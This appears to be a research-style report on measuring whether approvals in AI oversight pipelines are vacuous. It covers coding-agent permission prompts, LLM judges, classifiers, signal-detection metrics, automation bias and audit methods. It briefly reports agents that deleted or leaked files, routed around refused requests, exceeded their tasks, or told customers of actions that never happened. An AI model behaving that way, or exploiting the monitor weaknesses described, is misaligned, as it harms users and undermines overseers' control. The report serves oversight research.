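# Detecting vacuous approval in layered AI review and oversight pipelines

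## What makes an approval vacuous

An AI system often needs approval from a checker, which can be a person, a model or a program, before it runs a command, sends an answer or changes a codebase. Approval is vacuous when the checker approves bad items about as often as good ones, because it then carries little or no information about whether an item is good. Vacuous and real approvals look the same in a log, so an auditor needs tests to tell them apart.

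*Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a cautious setting in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before every file write and shell command, so nobody can start a large task and walk away. A developer who asks it to fix a failing test might approve requests to list a folder, run the test suite, install a package, edit a file and run the tests again, giving dozens of approvals in an afternoon. Nearly all of these commands are harmless. By the fortieth prompt, she may still be reading each request or just pressing a key to dismiss it, and the log will contain forty approvals either way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that builds up over such a run.

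Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That proves little by itself, since most of the prompts should be approved. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 testers it had hired for a coding study. It told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, and the other 910 approved it. The testers were working in a purpose-built environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the number to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so a careful engineer on her own machine may well do better.

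Those approvals were vacuous if the same testers rejected harmless commands as often as dangerous ones, 13.6% of the time. Anthropic did not publish the rejection rate for harmless commands. If it was 3%, roughly the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts of all kinds, the testers could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones a little.

### Who does the checking

The developer at her prompts is a human reviewer. Three other kinds of checker do similar work. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade or approve the output of another model or a person. A safety classifier is an automated filter that blocks or flags inputs, outputs or actions it scores as harmful. An approval chain puts two or more checkers in sequence, and the later ones may see only part of what the earlier ones saw.

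Most real systems chain several checks together. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026, permission rules apply first and decide any command that matches a pattern, although auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let arbitrary code run. Probes scan what the agent's tools return, such as web pages, for planted instructions. A classifier then examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for permission. At Adobe, one of the companies Anthropic cites, engineers then review the finished code changes. The labels overlap a little, since the auto mode classifier uses language-model tokens on every call and could pass for an LLM judge,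 but the measurements below apply to anything that gives a verdict.

Organisations also layer checks over longer spans of time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of human oversight, using hospital examples. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches performance across many cases and may retrain the model. In the compliance layer, an officer can order that retraining. Overseers in one layer pass flags and information to the next, so a radiologist who approves everything also deprives overseers in the higher layers of the evidence they rely on.

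### Four outcomes and two rates

An item is good or bad, and the checker approves or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Checker rejects | Checker approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad item** | Catch | Miss |
| **Good item** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of bad items that the checker rejects (catches divided by catches plus misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it rejects (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct approvals). Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how many bad items are in the pile.

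A checker gives vacuous approvals when its discrimination, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is at or near zero. Discrimination is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that rejects good items more often than bad ones. Statisticians call this measure Youden's J, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between LLM judges, either directly or rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

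Sources differ on which verdict counts as "positive". In this report it is rejection, as in medical screening, where a positive result means disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts "correct" as positive, so its "specificity" is the catch rate.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when bad items are rare. If 2% of items are bad, a checker that approves everything is right 98% of the time. Accuracy can also rank the worse of two working judges higher. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 samples, 8.3% of which contained safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations with a 15% false-alarm rate, and Judge B caught 57% with an 8% rate. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but A has the higher discrimination (catch rate minus false-alarm rate), 0.61 to 0.49. A team for which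 false alarms are especially harmful might still reasonably keep B, because discrimination gives a point of catch rate the same weight as a point of false-alarm rate. That weighting doesn't affect the diagnosis of vacuity, which depends only on whether the two rates are equal.

### Separation and threshold

A checker can change its two rates just by becoming stricter, without getting any better or worse at telling items apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates strictness from the ability to tell items apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

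In the theory every item gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Good items give varying amounts, which form a bell curve, and bad items form a second bell curve further along the same scale. The checker rejects whatever lies beyond a certain point, its threshold. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold is c, for criterion. Both follow from the two rates:

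d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. When d′ is 0, the two curves coincide and the checker can't distinguish the two cases. When c is 0, the threshold lies midway between the peaks. A positive c means the checker needs more evidence than that to reject, and a negative c means it needs less. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is the standard reference for the arithmetic.

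A recent experiment on AI overseers shows the two quantities coming apart. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models audit restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the customer's criteria or broke exactly one. Some came with an account of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly carried out, at increasing levels of detail. One might expect a long, confident account to lull the overseer. Instead the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one, while the catch rate stayed at 99% or above. Over the same range d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68, which is hardly a change, and c slid from −0.94 to −1.58. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, and anyone looking at accuracy alone would have concluded that the overseers had got worse at the job. They had become more suspicious, which calls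 for recalibration and not for a more capable model. (The review that exposed the broken criterion was always on screen, so the experiment does not settle whether a smooth account can hide a buried error.)

In this experiment, catch rate minus false-alarm rate fell from about 0.60 to 0.40 even though separation held steady, because the difference depends partly on the threshold. This matters little for detecting vacuity, since the difference and d′ are both zero exactly when the two rates are equal. d′ and c are worth the extra calculation when comparing two checkers, or one checker at two dates. However, their formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so small samples with perfect scores need a correction first.

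Small samples are a general problem here, and published results usually come with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed food-ordering agent in which human reviewers had found nine recurring faults. The automated gate had caught two of them, a catch rate of 22% with a wide interval, from 6.3% to 54.7%. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested LLM judges on a simulated customer-support desk. One judge raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real traffic were faulty, a rate of 3.6% would make nearly half of that judge's rejections wrong.

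### Why the approval rate does not settle it

Most organisations know their approval rate and neither of the two rates that matter. The three are connected. Write b for the bad-item rate, the share of incoming items that ought to be rejected. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate]

The bracket is the share of all items that the checker rejects. A share b of the items are bad, and the checker rejects those at the catch rate. It rejects the remaining good items at the false-alarm rate. Collot and colleagues give the bracket in this form, and Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent for LLM judges.

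Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 20 of them are bad. Reviewer A reads them, catches 16 of the bad ones, and wrongly rejects about 14 of the 980 good ones. Reviewer B has stopped reading and rejects 3% of items at random, perhaps to hide this.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items caught, of 20 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Good items rejected, of 980 | 14 | 29.4 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
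| Catch rate | 80% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.4% | 3% |
| Discrimination | 0.79 | 0 |
| d′ | 3.0 | 0 |
| c | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Bad items among the 970 approved | 4 | 19.4 |

Both reviewers reject 30 items and approve 970. The last row, the share of approved items that are bad, is the one an organisation ought to care about. That share drops from 2% to 0.4% with A as the reviewer, but stays at 2% with B. An item that B approves is therefore as likely to be bad as it was before B reviewed it.

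B may even be able to give a manager who asks an example of the review working. If B rejects 3% of items at random, the chance that it misses all 20 bad items in a batch is about 54%, so it will catch at least one in nearly half of such batches.

The formula also shows why the approval rate is so insensitive to discrimination. It can be rearranged as approval rate = 1 − false-alarm rate − b × discrimination, so discrimination is multiplied by b before it affects the approval rate. If b is 2% and the false-alarm rate is fixed, replacing a useless checker with a perfect one lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. A small change in the false-alarm rate can easily cancel out that difference.

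Discrimination is easier to see when the quality of the incoming items changes. If the bad-item rate rises by ten percentage points and each reviewer still rejects good and bad items at the same rates as before, A's overall rejection rate rises by about eight points and B's does not change. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case, a judge that marks every answer correct and so reports 100% whatever the true quality. No later calculation can recover the bad-item rate from such a judge's record, because the usual correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the rejection rate and divides by the discrimination, which is zero here.

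By the same formula, a low approval rate doesn't necessarily show careful review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its command prompts. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is probably right. But plans may also be flawed more often than commands, and users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one. All three would raise the rejection rate, but only greater scrutiny would mean that users are better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

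### Rejecting everything, and other partial cases

A checker that rejects everything is as uninformative as one that approves everything. One of Mohammadi's judges, an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 397 of 400 support-desk runs. Its catch rate on the 300 runs with a deliberate fault was 99%, which would look excellent if reported alone, but its false-alarm rate on the 100 faultless runs was 100%. Its discrimination was about −0.01, and the three runs it passed were all faulty. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in hardware design, where LLM reviewers of circuit code rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. It recommends measuring false rejections explicitly.

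Standing permissions are at the opposite extreme. In June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command outright. Viewed as a checker, such a rule has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero.

Most cases lie somewhere between, and a yes-or-no label does not fit them well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) says that the effectiveness of oversight in general comes in degrees, and that how much is enough depends on the setting. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose they rejected harmless commands at a steady 3%. Discrimination, the difference between the two rejection rates, would then have fallen from weak (0.14) to almost nothing (0.02) without the review visibly stopping at any point.

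An average over all faults can also hide a type of fault that the judge usually misses. A larger judge in Mohammadi's tests, with 14 billion parameters and instructions to check every step, scored 0.83 for discrimination overall. It scored 1.00 on four of the six types of fault, including refunds issued without the required eligibility check, but only 0.18 on invented promises, where the support agent tells the customer something that never happened. Even 0.18 overstates how well it detected most of these promises, which came in four wordings. The judge flagged one wording every time and the other three once in 42 attempts. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure in order, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. This judge's approval is good evidence that the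 agent checked eligibility, but almost no evidence that its reply was true. Any discrimination figure therefore needs a label naming the type of fault it covers.

### Three causes

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job. Without these, a checker can fail in three ways: it doesn't examine the work, it can't tell whether the work is acceptable, or it can tell but its verdict has no effect. The framework is about people, but models and programs can fail in the same ways.

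A checker that does not look has the evidence and the ability to judge it but does not use them, whether from fatigue, habit or long experience of a system that is usually right. Anthropic's testers seem to be an example. Those who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts could presumably recognise it as well as those who met it early on, so the drop from 17% to 5% was more likely caused by inattention than by lack of skill.

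A checker may work diligently and still be unable to tell faulty work from sound work. Mohammadi used a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge and gave it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. When the agent had skipped the eligibility check, its reply was identical, character for character, to the reply from a faultless run, so even a careful judge could not have distinguished the two. Across the four categories of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, but it flagged the matching faultless runs exactly as often. In other cases the checker has the evidence but lacks the expertise to interpret it. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between human monitors having the relevant cues, noticing them and interpreting them correctly.

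The rates alone can't separate these two causes, because a bored expert and an attentive novice can both have a discrimination of zero. Changing one condition at a time can separate them. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, its discrimination on those four categories rose from zero to 1.00. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its discrimination was 0.69. So most of the improvement came from what the model could see, and the rest came from what it was told to check. This was one model on one simulated desk, but the method would work on people too.

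The 8-billion-parameter judge that flagged nearly everything is harder to classify. In 222 of its 297 catches, it correctly identified the faulty step. Its output evidently contained some information about the faults, but its verdicts reflected none of it.

The remaining cause lies outside the checker, which may tell good from bad but have no effect on whether the item goes ahead. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, similarly contrasts a symbolic gesture with oversight that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). In the food-ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the LLM judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them because nobody had connected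 it to the judge's scores. An auditor who tested only the judge would have missed this failure, and one who tested only the gate would have wrongly concluded that the checker noticed nothing.

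## Why human reviewers stop checking

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how people check the output of machines, mostly using simulated cockpits and luggage scans. They found several mechanisms that make reviewers miss things. Each has its own trigger, so an auditor who knows which one is affecting a reviewer can predict when that reviewer will miss things.

### Automation bias

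Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong instruction even though other available information contradicts it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier, measured both. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid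 failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed all six. If each recommendation counts as an item to approve, they caught about 35% of the errors, even though the contradicting evidence was on the same screen.

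The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing 81% or 82% on average when it was 94%. They also did better overall than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. Anyone who scored only the total would have seen an improvement and missed the sharp drop in accuracy on the twelve events where the aid failed.

These were students with nothing at stake, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

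The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known demonstration with supposed AI advice, a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures to practice because the system was simulated. A real product that erred on 12 of 40 images would probably soon lose its users' trust.

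Later trials use real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and was free to consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because using the tool was optional, obedience to a procedure cannot explain the result.

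Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI recommendations helped a great deal and incorrect ones lowered accuracy below the unaided level. It adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which is a concern for anyone reviewing a long code change.

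People seem to notice when advice has changed their judgment without knowing whether the change was an improvement. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did.

A 2021 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova is more relevant to public decisions, although its participants were students, not officials. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, describes how 292 students predicted other people's scores in a maths test. The students received estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust them. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by smaller amounts. This happened whether the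 estimates came from the model or from people, so deference to machines can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the students could not tell which estimates were far off.

### Workload and long watches

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. They found that complacency occurs when a person's manual tasks compete for attention with the automated task they are supposed to monitor. Practice alone does not cure it. Skitka's joystick task ran without a break and took most of the students' attention, so their omission errors fit the description of complacency too.

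A developer supervising a coding agent is in much the same position as those students. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the same person has to both oversee the agent and use it to pursue her own goal. Approving a request is the quickest way for her to get back to her own work.

Vigilance decline is a drop in detection the longer someone keeps watch, and it can occur even when the watcher has no other task. The evidence for it transfers poorly to approvals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in the classic experiments watched for signals that appeared briefly and then vanished, whereas the images in a screening task stay put until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a reviewer can miss it only by answering without reading.

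The closest evidence for approvals is the planted-command experiment at Anthropic, where testers rejected the dangerous command less often later in a session. But testers who saw the command late had also answered more prompts and seen a longer run of harmless ones, and either could explain the drop even if time spent in the session had no effect.

### Rare bad items

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, and that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

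How often reviewers catch a target depends on how common that type of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who reliably catches missing tests may therefore miss a leaked password if one comes up only every two years.

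The main cause appears to be a shift in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which changing only target frequency raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. It reports that the threshold, c, consistently changed in these experiments, while d′ changed little. According to a leading account, two thresholds shift at once, so that searchers want more evidence before they call something a target and give up looking sooner.

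Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so her d′ is 2.56 and her c is 0. Bad items then become rare, and her miss rate rises from 10% to 35%. If her d′ has not changed, her false-alarm rate must have fallen to about 1.5%, and her c is now about 0.9. Her discrimination has dropped from 0.80 to 0.64, but her approvals still carry plenty of information. Rarity alone makes a reviewer more lax, but not enough to make her approvals vacuous.

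Some misses happen when a searcher who has answered "nothing there" many times in a row presses the key out of habit before she has finished looking. Searchers can catch these mistakes if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

The effect of rarity can depend on feedback. When people looked for road hazards or blast cells (immature blood cells), rarity raised their threshold for reporting a target only if the experimenters told them after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count borderline cases as targets. A developer who approves a command and sees nothing break gets something like a confirmation, so I expect her threshold for flagging a problem to rise.

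### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for it among people who work with coding agents, using 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The same share said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests all looked alike.

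These are self-reports, and the true decline is probably steeper. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task, although this result does not separate the effect of habituation from that of the other mechanisms.

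An auditor could in principle tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. Habituation should weaken when the prompt looks different, and vigilance should recover after a break. If the reviewer's threshold for flagging an item has shifted because bad items are rare, it should stay there until the reviewer expects more bad items.

### Causes outside the reviewer

Some reviewers stop checking because the approval prompt gives them nothing to check. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

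An uninformative approval prompt shows a command but not its effect. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense shell script with several chained commands. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An ordinary build command can trigger a malicious dependency that reads the user's private login key, and even an attentive reviewer could not see that from the prompt. Mohammadi's LLM judge faced the same problem when it had to grade identical replies from faulty and faultless runs.

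Bad prompts also contributed to the 80 automatic approvals. Zhong and colleagues argue that users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The 105 in 290 is not a failure rate for human review, because the reports are only those that people chose to publish, mostly on the software site GitHub, and nobody counted the sessions in which review worked or nothing went wrong.

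Time also limits how much reviewers check. Reading 200 prompts at 30 seconds each would take an hour and forty minutes. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading none of what the agent wrote. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

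Reviewers also have little reason to read requests when refusing them appears to change nothing. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the alternative was harmless. An employee who lacks the authority to delay a release has similarly little reason to check it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also gradually erodes the skills and situational awareness a person needs to oversee it. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence on AI agents in particular is still early.

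### When trust is earned

Approving more readily is not always a lapse. If an agent has worked well for months, its owner has good reason to expect that the next command is fine, and reading every command costs her time. Reading is worthwhile when

bad-item rate × catch rate when reading × cost of a miss > cost of reading

Suppose one command in 2,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads carefully would catch 80% of the harmful ones, and a miss takes two hours to repair. Reading then saves about three seconds per command on average, so if reading a command takes ten seconds, the reviewer is right to skip it. If a miss would instead destroy a 40-hour week of work, reading saves about 58 seconds per command, and the reviewer should read.

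Some of the evidence fits this account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably, while 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People would behave this way if they were directing their attention to where it is most useful. Skitka's aided students also gave more correct responses in total than the unaided ones.

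Other evidence fits this explanation badly. The same students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong recommendations, even with accurate gauges in front of them. A run of fifty harmless commands is also weak grounds for trust, since it is compatible with almost 6% of commands being harmful, and it hardly justifies approving a fifty-first that is visibly dangerous. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the clicks may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline.

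Trust and inattention both predict faster and more frequent approvals, so telling them apart requires testing what changes the reviewer's catch rate. An auditor could take two agents, one with a long clean record and one with recent visible errors, and place equally dangerous and equally readable commands early and late in a session with each. If trust is the cause, the reviewer will catch more from the agent with the poor record and more where the stakes are high. How far she is into the session will matter little, since fifty more clean commands barely add to a long record. If inattention is the cause, her catch rate will fall late in the session with both agents, even for the most destructive commands, and recover after a break. No experiment above varied both the agent's record and the reviewer's position in the session.

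If a developer approves an agent's commands without reading them, her approvals are vacuous, even when the agent has earned her trust and she is right not to read them. Her organisation may have good reason to drop the review, but it should not count these approvals as a safeguard.

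## Reading the approval record

An auditor usually starts with the log, because it already exists and reading it interrupts nobody. A typical log has one row per decision, with the reviewer's name, the time the item arrived, the time of the verdict, the verdict and any comments. It rarely records whether the item was good, and without that nobody can calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The auditor therefore has to look for patterns that inattention would produce, though each also has an innocent explanation.

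### Approval rates near 100%

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users approved 97.1% of requests from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, during one week of interactive command-line sessions. This is close to Anthropic's figure of 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts. Kiro requested approval for only 15.8% of its actions, so users refused about one in 220 of all actions.

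Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but a careful reviewer could also approve 97% of items if few of them were bad.

Amazon has since added an option for Kiro's users to have an LLM review any action that their permission rules don't cover. In a week of internal use, the LLM approved roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed, passed about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. It approves about as often as people did, though perhaps on a different mix of actions, and few would conclude from the rate alone that it had stopped examining them. Blocks are equally weak evidence that a checker works. Anthropic reports that its auto mode classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto and calls this evidence that the classifier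 works, but a classifier that blocked commands at random would also leave blocks in the log.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the US government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists, has faced the same suspicion over a far more lopsided record. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In July 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that these figures covered only final applications. The government often changed an application beforehand, or withheld it after learning that a judge would not approve it. The court then kept count for three months, and Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

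A checker that approves almost everything may still be reading carefully. If it does its rejecting before the formal verdict, its approval rate will be close to 100% however strict it is. This can happen in an AI pipeline when a developer interrupts the agent and tells it to try a different command, or when a code reviewer criticises three drafts and approves the fourth. In either case, a log of final verdicts will contain only the final approval. An auditor should therefore count revisions and withdrawals as well.

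Walton's figures do not prove that the judges could tell sound applications from unsound ones. The court approved all four of the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, but in December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The court normally hears only the government's side, so even a judge who questions every draft has little chance of noticing a fact that the FBI left out.

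### Comparing two kinds of decision

A second approval rate from the same users rules out some explanations. Claude Code's users approve 97% of command prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent proposes. They evidently know how to refuse, and they do not accept everything the agent suggests. An auditor who had only the 97% could not have excluded either possibility. (The published figures pool all users, so the people who turn down plans may not be the ones who wave commands through.)

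The gap still doesn't show that users have stopped reading commands. Reviewer A from the earlier example, with her catch rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1.4%, would reject 3% of commands if 2% of them were bad, and 39% of plans if 48% of them were bad. The share of bad plans could be that high because a plan counts as bad here whenever it isn't what she wants, and she may only discover what she wants by seeing the wrong thing written down.

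Comparing decisions of the same kind at different levels of risk is more informative. Permission prompts are easy to sort by what the command does, such as listing a folder, installing a package or deleting files. Most respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they look harder at riskier requests. A log of people approving deletions as quickly and as often as folder listings would cast doubt on that claim. The pattern could still have an innocent explanation, since the agent might only ask to delete things that should be deleted.

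The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a split of this kind in hiring. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software scores job applicants red, amber or green. He was trained to review every score, but in practice he reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Averaging time spent or comments written over all applicants would make him look reasonably diligent. An auditor has to split the record by the software's recommendation to see that he rubber-stamps the red scores.

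### One reviewer over time

A reviewer's own past is often a better baseline than a colleague's record, because her temperament and her employer's rules probably haven't changed much. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to test whether people who review AI-written code become more lenient with practice. Its data came from public GitHub projects in 2025, where coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and Codex had submitted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to the project. The study followed the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. It put each person's reviews in order and pooled them into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

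| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only, no verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while requests for changes fell by 5.6 points and reviews that gave comments but no verdict fell by 8.9. Between the first and second halves of their records, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

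Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approval. Pull requests did not get smaller over the period. One agent's improvement doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9 or 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. They also fitted a separate model for each reviewer, with the number of reviews so far and the calendar date as rival predictors, and the number of reviews accounted for nearly all of the rise. This last check is weaker than it looks, because the two predictors rise together for any one person, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer from which to separate them.

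For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects; 728 people had reviewed both kinds. In January 2025 reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval had risen for the agents and fallen to 29.1% for the humans, putting the agents about 10 points ahead. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen.

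However, this comparison pools all reviewers by calendar month, and only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods to be followed individually. Teams may also have given more of their simple jobs to agents as the year went on. The work left for people would then have been harder, and the rates would have moved apart in the same way even if everyone reviewed as carefully as before. The agents' pull requests stayed the same size, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because size is a rough guide to difficulty.

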